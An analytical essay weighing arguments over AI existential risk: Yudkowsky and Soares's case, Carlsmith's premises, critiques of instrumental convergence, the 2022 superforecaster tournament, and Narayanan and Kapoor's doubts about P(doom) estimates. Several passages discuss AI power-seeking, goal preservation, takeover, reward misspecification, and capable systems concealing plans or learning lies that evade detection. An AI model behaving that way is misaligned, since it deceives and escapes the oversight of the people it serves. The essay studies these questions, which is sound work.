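Yudkowsky and Soares think the burden of proof belongs on the other side. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (quoted in *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*), they say they are not clever enough to predict things that are hard to predict, but that what happens to everyone if somebody builds superintelligence soon can, "with enough background knowledge and careful reasoning, be an easy call". This is a very strong form of the normative claim.

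Yudkowsky and Soares start from how companies make AI. Engineers train a modern system rather than writing its goals line by line, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce drives that nobody chose. Soares discussed this with the podcaster Spencer Greenberg in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (Greenberg, 2025), along with the comparison between AI training and human evolution. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people invented contraception.

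A superintelligence with strange goals could kill people without hating them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow quotes Yudkowsky's best-known line on the subject: "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

In his review of Carlsmith's report, Soares argued that survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many things to go right. He expected governments and companies to respond so badly that they could fail even if alignment were not especially hard. He also expected few useful warnings, because he thought few AI systems would be both capable enough to do great damage and weak enough for people to correct. He gave an 85 per cent chance that people will be able to build APS systems by 2070, a 95 per cent chance that alignment will then be much the harder task, and a 95 per cent chance of catastrophe if both are true. Multiplying these gives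 a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe.

Eli Lifland makes a related complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He thinks Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask how people might avoid a catastrophe, when they should ask how the world could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Asking the second question makes it harder to feel reassured when one danger passes, because another developer may build another system the following year.

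But the form of the argument can't change the probability. If catastrophe requires six things to happen, then people are safe if any one of them doesn't, and a consistent person gets the same answer from either description. Carlsmith checked his own figures by rewriting the argument as a list of ways for things to go well. The disagreement is over what the world is like. Survival is easy if one good technical method would make every later system safe, and hard if every developer has to get it right every time.

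A review of the book in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls its central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The first two correspond closely to Carlsmith's premises on alignment difficulty and disempowerment, and the third is about whether people will get useful warnings. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore depends on much the same questions as Carlsmith's, but they are far more confident that the answers are bad.

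### When multiplying misleads

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. His article listed six stages Trump would have to get through, and even odds at each stage would give a 1.6 per cent chance overall. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky uses the forecast in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* to illustrate how multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make almost anything look improbable.

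One problem is that people don't fully treat the steps as conditional. Someone judging Trump's chances at a late stage should imagine he has already won the earlier ones, which would make him a much stronger candidate than he had seemed in August. Yudkowsky, in a passage Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, says even people who know this find it hard to change their minds enough about something they are only imagining. The same could happen with AI. A reader who imagines systems that have already done a trillion dollars of damage should also imagine that the safeguards have failed and that companies used the systems anyway.

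People also hesitate to call any step nearly certain. Ten steps at 90 per cent each multiply to about 35 per cent, but ten at 99 per cent multiply to about 90. With enough steps, this hesitation alone can push any probability towards zero, according to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference entry that draws on Yudkowsky's account. The entry describes people who have read about overconfidence as especially prone to this error. If that is right, some of what students learn about good reasoning would lower their estimates of AI risk.

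Catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false. Carlsmith accepts this, and says he would add a percentage point or two for such cases. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even if there were no strong incentive to build it.

Silver's forecast isn't much evidence that multiplying the probabilities of steps is unreliable in general. Events with a 2 per cent chance should happen one time in fifty, and people remember the times they do. Carlsmith also points out that some events require many things to happen, and that an argument with only two or three premises may have unstated steps. He tried a three-premise version and again got about 5 per cent, though he admits he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

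The superforecasters provide a slightly better test. They put the chance that all six premises are true at 1 per cent, five times the product of their separate medians, as one would expect if multiplying understates the risk. But medians for separate questions may not multiply to the median for the whole, even if every forecaster is consistent. And even if the fallacy explained the entire fivefold difference, Soares's estimate would still be 77 times theirs, so most of their disagreement with him must be about AI.

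A long list of dangers can be as misleading as a long list of safeguards. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how someone can make an event look likely by listing many separate ways it could happen and slightly overestimating the chance of each. If ten independent routes to disaster each have a 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one is 40 per cent, but if each has a 1 per cent chance, it is under 10 per cent. This error is easy to make because people are poor at telling 1 per cent from 5.

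Stories can mislead too, because added detail makes people more prone to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake the forecasters made about Poland. Yudkowsky and Soares devote the middle part of their book to a detailed story of human extinction, so their readers could make the same mistake. They acknowledge this in *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, where they say that the story "isn't a prediction" and that each choice they made in writing it may seem plausible only in isolation. They think the ending is far more predictable than the route, as one can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without predicting the moves. That is a legitimate kind of argument, but it needs evidence from outside the story that the AI would outmatch humans as a grandmaster outmatches a beginner.

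### Would it want power?

The premises on alignment difficulty and high-impact failures depend on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. For example, an AI told to fetch coffee can't do it if someone switches it off. Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that such means help with a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

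One can resist this by denying that AI systems will have goals of the relevant kind. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) argues that the term "goal-directed" is vague, and that goal-directed systems need not develop goals fundamentally opposed to human values. A system might pursue an aim in one setting without pursuing it everywhere at any cost. Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply point by point in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. They say that earlier work already answers some of her objections and that others disappear if the argument is stated slightly differently. They also think that existing alignment techniques are probably not enough to prevent a catastrophe. Their reply helps only if the restated argument still supports a high probability of catastrophe, and philosophers have since examined closely whether it does.

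Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides instrumental convergence into claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve most goals. A stronger claim is that most agents would therefore pursue power, and a much stronger one is that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe needs the strongest claim, but he thinks its defenders have mostly supported the weakest.

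Proponents of the argument usually say that a misaligned AI, one whose values are wrong, won't have the scruples that stop Thorstad from robbing banks. He answers that almost any system will be misaligned to some degree. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned. To cause a catastrophe, an AI's values would have to be so far off that it would accept the disempowerment of humanity in order to get something else.

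Researchers do have examples of training that went wrong. An AI agent that earned rewards for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see learned to put a bucket over its head. Another had learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks these were very simple systems and that larger ones are less likely to make such mistakes, because they understand what people mean. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

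That test shows that the model could recognise the right answer, but it is weak evidence of how a more capable system would act with real power. A system that planned to take control would also refuse, as Thorstad more or less acknowledges when he says that such a system would hardly tell people its plans. A very capable system is therefore about equally likely to give a reassuring answer whether or not it is dangerous. GPT-4o probably could not have carried out such a deception, so its answer is some evidence that training can give a system ordinary moral responses. It is little evidence about whether those responses would survive in a system that could ignore people without risk to itself.

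Gallow takes a more mathematical approach. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He asks which choices she would be more likely than not to make, or at least more likely to make than if she chose at random. Bostrom's argument seems to predict that, whatever she wanted, she would try to survive, improve herself and gather resources.

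Gallow finds that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. She will also often want to keep her present desires, since a future self with different ones might not pursue what she wants now. And she tends to keep her options open. Suppose that she can take one of five prizes, which become available on successive days. If her desires are random, there is a one in five chance that the first prize is her favourite, so there is a four in five chance that she will wait.

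None of this amounts to a drive to survive or dominate. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can stop safely or play Russian roulette, and gets the same choice again each time she survives. Stopping ends the game, while playing gives her more possible choices later, so the tendency to keep options open can make her more likely to risk her life. He also points out that one option can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked to name a number up to a billion will choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they probably won't choose either. He concludes that random desires support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly, if at all.

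Gallow grants Bostrom the assumption of random desires for the sake of argument, but considers it fair to object that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things it could want. We can learn little about real systems by counting possible goals unless we know which goals training tends to produce. A defender of the argument can reply that if a system is powerful enough, even a slight error in the goals it learns would be enough for catastrophe, but this is a claim about training, which counting possible goals doesn't support.

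Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, responds to Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's argument, and gives the worried side its best philosophical support among these papers. He agrees with them that nobody had yet given a satisfactory general proof that agents pursue power by default. In his model, an agent faces a tree of choices and chance events and picks whatever has the highest expected value. He finds some truth in the claim for such agents, but it is often little help in predicting what they will do. One option might give an agent a fortune and another a laboratory. Without knowing the agent's goals, we can't say which option gives it more power, so we can't predict which it will choose.

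The exception is an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An option that lets it bring about almost any outcome will be attractive whatever its goals are. Instrumental convergence is therefore most useful for predicting the behavior of the systems people worry about most. But the argument then depends on the AI already having a realistic chance of taking over, which is what the superforecasters doubt. Tarsney defends only the instrumental convergence step, and he isn't sure that alignment will be hard.

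Even the idea that a rational agent will protect its goals has critics. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that an agent that drops a goal is not failing to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. One reply in the LessWrong discussion of the paper is that people will probably build systems that want to preserve their goals anyway, because humans are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for making very useful systems that are not. This seems right to me, but it is a prediction about what companies will build rather than a defense of the claim about all rational agents.

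### Could people stop it?

An AI system that seeks power still has to get it. It might need money, computers, human helpers and secrecy, and Carlsmith points out that people would defend all of these, probably with the help of other AI systems. A chip factory costs billions of dollars, and experiments take time however quickly a machine thinks. But he also allows that many competing systems could leave humans without power even if no one system conquered the world, much as humans have power over chimpanzees without any single person ruling them.

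The psychologist Steven Pinker, who has written a book on rationality, rejects the prediction of doom, which makes him a difficult case for the view that careful reasoning reliably leads to it. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Hanania, who published an email debate with Pinker, calls him one of the "smartest anti-doomers alive". According to Carlsmith, Pinker has pointed to physical limits on how fast anyone can develop new computer hardware, and to failed predictions of nuclear catastrophe. Both points bear on disempowerment. If progress has to wait for factories and experiments, people have longer to notice a problem, and the history of nuclear weapons suggests that they can sometimes control a very dangerous technology.

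Pinker also told The New York Times (2021), in *Steven Pinker Thinks Your Sense of Imminent Doom Is Wrong*, that values are neither rational nor irrational, a point he credits to the philosopher David Hume. He was talking about people, but if the same is true of machines, greater intelligence would not by itself give a machine the goal of dominating anyone. Bostrom could accept this, since he too separates intelligence from goals. He argues that a machine could seek power as a means to some other goal. Hume's principle also implies that greater intelligence would not by itself make the machine care about people.

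Pinker also objects to the effects of pessimism. In a passage quoted in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, he cites a 2013 survey of people in four English-speaking countries. Most of those who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the grim outlook meant they should focus on looking after themselves and those they love. This may be a good reason to describe a danger carefully, but it is not evidence of how large the danger is.

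Carlsmith expects warnings before a catastrophe. Weaker systems might lie, escape from test environments or take resources without permission while people could still correct them. Serious failures might then lead to recalls, new laws or international agreements. He points out that nuclear accidents contributed to large cuts in nuclear power, and that people have largely refrained from human cloning. He says he would have predicted in 1950 that nuclear weapons would spread further than they have. These cases support the superforecasters' low figure for disempowerment.

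But he argues that warnings might not be enough. People may notice a problem and still fail to solve it, and some actors may go ahead because they think the risk is small or the profit is worth it. He compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but emissions were still a serious problem decades later.

The time available for correction also depends on how fast AI improves. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would take over the work of improving AI, and people might have very little time between the first serious warning and a system they could not control. Carlsmith's argument doesn't require an explosion, but he agrees that rapid progress would make correction harder. Thorstad has separately questioned whether anyone could, by 2070, build systems powerful enough to disempower humanity.

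The warnings might also become rarer as the danger grows. If developers penalise a system whenever they catch it lying, they may teach it to be honest or to tell only the lies they won't detect. They would see fewer lies in both cases, and a more capable system would be better at predicting which lies they could catch.

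## Skilled forecasters who judge the risk to be low

If learning to reason well about probability makes people worry about superhuman AI, superforecasters should be very worried. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues identified them in US government-funded forecasting tournaments in the 2010s. Volunteers estimated the chances of events such as foreign elections and protests, usually within the next year or two, and the researchers put the most accurate 2 per cent into elite teams. They also trained some volunteers to reason with probabilities, average several estimates and look for base rates (how often an event has happened in similar past cases). The training improved those volunteers' calibration.

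Superforecasters therefore practise much of what the rationalist community teaches, and unlike most people who do, they have forecasting records that others have checked. Yet in the 2022 tournament, their median estimate was a 0.38 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

### The 2022 tournament

Tetlock helps to run the Forecasting Research Institute, which held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. The organisers hoped that the two groups would learn from each other. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published after the first questions had resolved, the organisers also wanted to find out whether people who are accurate on short-range questions tend to hold particular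 views about the long run.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the four stages in *#200*, a podcast interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. In the third stage the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team read the forecasts of other teams and could revise again. Participants had to explain their reasoning throughout, and wrote more than five million words.

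Accuracy about the year 2100 is hard to reward because nobody will know the answer for decades. For questions about events after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecast and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others best earned the highest scores. The organisers also gave prizes for explanations that helped other people forecast better. Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to think carefully about what a well-informed person would conclude, but if everyone makes the same mistake, the people who predict that mistake will still score well.

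The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The table gives each group's median forecast for 2100 as of 31 October 2022, when forecasting closed. For AI and nuclear war, the experts are the specialists in each field.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
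| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear war causes extinction | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

The superforecasters thought AI more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction, but about half as likely to cause a catastrophe. Their median estimate for a nuclear catastrophe was 4 per cent. They gave AI only a 0.01 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by the end of 2030, and a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction by then.

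Individual answers varied widely around these medians. In the first stage, superforecasters' answers for extinction by AI before the end of 2030 ranged from zero to 21.9 per cent. An answer of exactly zero is odd from someone who uses Bayes' rule, because no evidence could raise it. Some may have entered zero to mean a very small number, though.

Existential catastrophe, as defined at the start, includes a permanent loss of human control in which most people survive. The tournament did not ask about that outcome, so the superforecasters' estimate for existential catastrophe would presumably have been higher than 0.38 per cent. The separate group that judged Carlsmith's premises in 2023, which included loss of power, gave his whole argument a 1 per cent probability of being true.

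*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" between the groups after months of discussion. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (July 2023), even among the most active participants, few changed their minds, despite financial incentives to persuade others. The institute asked a few of the forecasters again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most kept their original answers.

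The superforecasters did accept the weakest meaning of "dangerous", that the problem deserves serious attention, though they put the probability of extinction far below what Yudkowsky or Soares would. Surveys before and after the tournament asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, and how they would assign 100 new researchers. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time. When the second survey asked how they would divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on such risks, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second.

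### Why their numbers were low

The superforecasters expected AI research to keep progressing. Their median date for an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, was 2060, compared with 2046 for the AI experts. They expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2050, and the experts expected it by 2038.

The two groups disagreed much more about what such systems would do to the world. The AI experts gave a 25 per cent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in a single year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2 or 3 per cent. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13 per cent, where AGI meant cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or an equally profound change. The superforecasters seem to have expected AI to pass impressive tests long before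 it transformed the economy, which would leave people time to notice problems and make rules.

The superforecasters would still have disagreed with the pessimists if they had been convinced that AGI was coming sooner. Among those who answered the later survey, the median probability of extinction by AI before 2100 was 0.225 per cent. When the organisers told them to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, the median rose to 1 per cent. On the same assumption, the median for extinction before 2200 was 3 per cent. Most of their disagreement with the pessimists must therefore be about what happens after people build AGI.

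Many of their written explanations focused on how hard it would be to kill nearly everyone. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara, and that uncontacted tribes number perhaps ten thousand people, twice the number of survivors below which humanity would count as extinct. Another thought that an AI at war with humanity would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers in Papua New Guinea than to exterminate the world's raccoons. The AI would also have to overcome several nuclear-armed militaries while still gathering computer chips, mines and robots.

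Other participants replied that an AI might invent weapons nobody has thought of, or kill people as a side effect of something else. One of their examples was an AI that lowers oxygen levels in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, which would kill people in the villages without anyone having to hunt for them.

Killing everyone would be difficult, which is a good reason to think extinction is much less likely than a catastrophe. The superforecasters judged it between five and six times less likely. But that difficulty offers little reassurance about loss of control, because an AI that ignored the villagers of Papua New Guinea could still take every important decision about humanity's future away from people.

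The superforecasters mainly expected human caution to limit that danger. Several teams expected that people would keep AI away from nuclear weapons, since a faster decision to launch adds risk and brings little benefit. They also expected governments to regulate AI if it became threatening. One team argued that forecasters tend to underestimate defences in situations without a base rate, and that growing interest in AI safety made a breakthrough more likely.

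They also distrusted the people making the predictions. Researchers and enthusiasts had been saying for decades that human-level AI was near. Sceptics recalled that the internet had done less for economic growth than its promoters forecast. Two members of one team advised giving little weight to Yudkowsky because, they said, he was extremely confident, made unsupported claims and had been wrong before. Someone who reasons like this can reject an argument for catastrophe without finding the mistake in it, just as Alexander could reject Velikovsky's claims without refuting them.

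### Which past cases to count

The two groups often agreed on risks that can be estimated from historical data. They gave almost identical estimates of about 0.004 per cent for extinction from causes outside human control, such as an asteroid. Karger takes this as evidence that the experts were not simply more alarmed about everything. Scott Alexander adds the case of natural pandemics in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Using several centuries of data, he estimates the chance of a severe pandemic at about 25 per cent a century, or 20 per cent by 2100. The experts said 8 per cent and the superforecasters 4 per cent, and both figures seem reasonable to him, given how much medicine has improved.

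Superhuman AI has no track record, so a forecaster has to decide which past cases it resembles. Psychologists call predicting from similar past cases the outside view. A student who wants to know when she will finish her thesis takes the outside view if she asks how long other students took, and the inside view if she goes through the chapters she has left to write. The outside view usually gives a later and more accurate date, because her plan leaves out the delays she has not thought of.

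Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's former co-blogger, is the best-known defender of the outside view on AI. They debated it on *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. Yudkowsky thought an intelligence explosion might take one AI system from a research project to overwhelming power within weeks or less. Hanson looked at past periods when growth suddenly became much faster. The human population doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging. The economy doubled about every thousand years after the invention of farming, and has doubled about every fifteen years since the industrial revolution.

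Hanson's outside view allows for another jump in growth as large as those that came with farming and industry, which would make the world economy double in weeks or months. But no single tribe invented farming and conquered the world with it, and the first countries to industrialise could not stop others from copying them. Hanson expected AI to improve in a similar way, through many small advances that rivals would buy, copy and build on. If he is right, no single system will get far enough ahead to defeat everyone else.

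Yudkowsky objected that farming and industry had not changed the human brain, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would be changing the mind that does the inventing. He thought the closest precedent for that was the evolution of human intelligence, which gave one species of ape power over all the others. Hanson distrusted this comparison because it relied on an untested theory of intelligence, while economists had already used theories of growth to explain many other cases.

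Some invented counts show how much depends on this choice. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate a probability from a small number of cases. If an event has happened s times in n cases, the rule puts the chance of it happening next time at:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The extra numbers stop "it has never happened" from turning into "it is impossible".

Suppose a forecaster compares superhuman AI with fifty earlier technologies that changed the world, from fire to nuclear weapons. None caused human extinction, so the rule gives a 1/52 chance of extinction, or about 2 per cent. A second forecaster compares it with the arrival of a more capable species. She counts four other kinds of human alive when *Homo sapiens* was spreading across the world: the Neanderthals, the Denisovans, and the small humans of Flores and Luzon. All four are extinct, so for her the rule gives 5/6, or about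 83 per cent, though scientists still argue about how much our ancestors had to do with those extinctions.

Neither forecaster has made an arithmetic mistake, and neither has yet looked at evidence about AI. The first starts with odds of 1 to 51 that AI leads to extinction, and the second starts with odds of 5 to 1. To reach the second's starting odds, the first would need evidence that is 255 times as probable if AI leads to extinction as if it does not.

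The estimate depends on the number of cases as well as the kind. If the first forecaster counts a thousand inventions instead of fifty, his answer drops to about 0.1 per cent. Forecasters often mix several comparisons for this reason, but the result then depends heavily on the weights. Someone who gives 99 per cent of the weight to the thousand inventions and 1 per cent to the extinct humans gets 0.9 per cent, more than twice the superforecasters' median.

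Humanity's perfect record of surviving new technologies is also less reassuring than it looks, because if one had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it. Counting smaller disasters partly avoids this problem. Alexander doubts that anything in recorded history has killed a tenth of humanity within five years, although he thinks Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about a fifth over several decades.

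People sometimes call this kind of dispute reference class tennis, because each side can keep answering with a new comparison. The comparisons are not equally arbitrary, though, because people design AI systems, test them and decide where to use them, and Neanderthals had no such control over *Homo sapiens*. The comparison with species fits only if AI systems come to have goals of their own and people fail to control them, while the one with technologies requires that AI systems remain tools. Each forecaster has therefore assumed an answer to the questions about alignment and control that Carlsmith's premises were meant to settle.

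### How much the low numbers should count

Superforecasters have beaten other people at prediction, so it seems sensible to move at least part of the way towards their view. *Are extreme probabilities for P(doom) epistemically justifed?*, a LessWrong discussion, includes both this argument and the blunt reply that such low figures show the superforecasters were not really answering the question.

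The superforecasters' record covers the wrong kind of question. They proved their skill on events at most about two years away, and most of what researchers know about forecasting comes from events with a probability between 20 and 80 per cent. Extinction by 2100 is outside both ranges. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post on the EA Forum, cites a review by Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones. The superforecasters also made at least one early mistake about AI in the near future. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, but GPT-4 had reportedly already cost $63 million by mid-2023.

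The reciprocal scores give the low estimates some support. Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk, and the best fifth of the superforecasters gave a median estimate of 0.088 per cent for extinction by AI before 2100. But superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting one another, while both groups predicted the experts about equally well. Many superforecasters know each other and have spent years discussing forecasts, so their advantage may come from familiarity.

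If AI does not drive humanity extinct this century, that will not settle the disagreement either. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of this outcome is 99.6 per cent, and the experts' is 97 per cent. The outcome is therefore only about 1.03 times as probable on the superforecasters' view as on the experts', so it would be almost no evidence for one view over the other.

Some participants thought the debate had been too shallow to reveal much. Alexander quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster worried about AI, who noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with. The tournament had 59 questions, and McCluskey thought the discussion should have concentrated on a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many of his fellow superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, and he could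 not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He had one clear success, with someone who doubted that an AI could ever understand causes, by referring them to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

Another participant had the opposite complaint, that most of the people worried about AI knew machine learning only superficially and had not dealt with the best criticisms of their view. In comments under the institute's announcement, others described slow written exchanges with anonymous teammates. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten the details of his own forecast. These accounts weaken the tournament as evidence that the disagreement would survive a good debate. They do less to show that the low forecasts were wrong, since poor discussion would have kept mistaken experts from changing their minds too. The institute ran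 a longer debate about AI alone in 2023.

The experts' median of 3 per cent may be higher than that of AI experts in general, because experts who were already worried may have been more willing to spend months on a tournament about existential risk. About 42 per cent of the experts who took part had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

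Some forecasters with excellent records are much more worried than the tournament's superforecasters. Samotsvety, a small team that has done very well in forecasting competitions, published its estimates in September 2022, while the tournament was still running. Thirteen of its forecasters together gave a 25 per cent chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, assuming that no other catastrophe came first. Eli Lifland put the risk at about 30 per cent by 2070 when he reviewed Carlsmith's report that year. Lifland is a member of Samotsvety, so the two estimates are not independent, but they make it hard to argue that a good record in forecasting leads to a low estimate.

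Part of the gap arises because Samotsvety was estimating the chance of a takeover, which might leave most people alive, while tournament participants were forecasting deaths. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 25 per cent and 2.13 per cent. Samotsvety's members may have known more about AI and thought about it for longer, or they may have spent more time around people who were already worried.

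Estimates on Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many volunteers and has a strong record, fell in between. In the summer of 2022 its users put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 6 per cent, and a year later at 15 per cent. Alexander calculated that if the superforecasters had raised their estimate by the same factor, they would have reached about 5 per cent. He suspected that they would have raised it less, because most of them already expected AGI by 2100 and mainly doubted that it would cause a disaster.

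Alexander found the tournament's results uncomfortable. He usually allows himself to disagree with experts who have bad incentives or reason poorly about probability, but neither seemed true of forecasters chosen for reasoning well about it. Before reading the results, he put the chance that AI would cause extinction at 33 per cent. He tried to give weight to the forecasters' views, but McCluskey's description of their arguments made him less willing to defer to them. He lowered his estimate only to 20 or 25 per cent, still more than fifty times the superforecasters' median.

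## The view that these probabilities mean little

Alexander and the superforecasters both thought it made sense to estimate the probability of extinction, though they disagreed about how likely it is. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two computer scientists at Princeton University, think nobody has good grounds for such an estimate. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that governments should not base decisions on forecasts of AI catastrophe. If the estimates are only guesses, that undermines the claim that careful reasoning leads to concern, because turning a belief into a probability is one of the first things the rationalist community teaches.

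Their standard is partly political. They think a liberal government should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it stopped companies from releasing AI models openly, for example, it would owe everyone who expected to benefit from them an explanation based on more than a forecaster's hunch.

### Where a number could come from

A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases, but for superhuman AI the estimate depends heavily on which cases the forecaster picks. Car insurers also have to choose which cases to use, though their estimates might vary by only 20 per cent as a result. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this is a difference of degree, but they think extinction by AI is so unlike anything on record that no set of past cases can show whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of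 it.

A good enough theory can support a probability estimate when there are no past cases to count. For asteroids, scientists extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and they use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computation a human brain performs and used that to predict when computers will match it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these predictions far shakier than those behind the asteroid estimates, and the predictions don't address whether people would stay in control.

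The only remaining basis for these probabilities is the forecaster's own judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it very close to zero. The two figures differ by a factor of at least a hundred. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written explanations and found the kind of speculation anyone might engage in, with no quantitative models of what would happen after people built powerful AI.

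A good track record is normally a reason to trust a forecaster, but it is weak evidence of how well they estimate the probability of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, even for one-in-a-million events. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one question in a hundred. For the first forecaster to have a 95 per cent chance of getting the better score, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, which scores people by the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened. Under the Brier score, each would need to make about a trillion.

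Those enormous figures depend on the two forecasters answering different questions. If they answered the same ones, much of the luck would cancel out, and about a hundred thousand questions would be enough under the logarithmic rule. If every question was about an event with less than a 1 per cent chance, about a thousand would be enough. Asking that many is feasible, but it would still be unclear whether skill at predicting rare floods and coups carries over to predictions about superhuman AI.

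People also interpret the same number very differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times too high for an optimist. They think experts are expressing vague fears as precise-looking numbers, and that policymakers then take only a vague fear from them.

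One reader of the essay added that P(doom) leaves out what people should do about the danger. An astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because there would be no AI without human activity, and companies work on controlling their systems anyway to have something to sell. Policymakers need to know how much a particular measure would change the risk, which a single overall probability doesn't include.

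These objections apply most strongly to using a number to justify coercion. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting AI risk as an academic activity, and they say that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. They discuss only reasons why estimates might be too high, because they think the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict AI. That may be a good rule for governments, but someone wondering whether to worry isn't restricting anybody, and has as much reason to avoid underestimating the risk as overestimating it.

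### Policies that do not need a number

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. They would still use forecasts of more ordinary things, such as AI's effects on jobs, provided the question is meaningful. More than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus together gave a 96 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams.

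Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) develops the alternative. It describes what they regard as the median outcome, in which AI changes society much as earlier technologies did, without giving it a probability. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal in itself and to prepare for catastrophes through resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from shocks. According to a summary in Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), this includes protecting democratic institutions, building the technical and policy skills that defences require, and taking measures that help however AI develops, as well as some that assume AI will stay under human control. In slides for a talk of the same name, Narayanan reduces the advice to improving resilience and promoting diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy.

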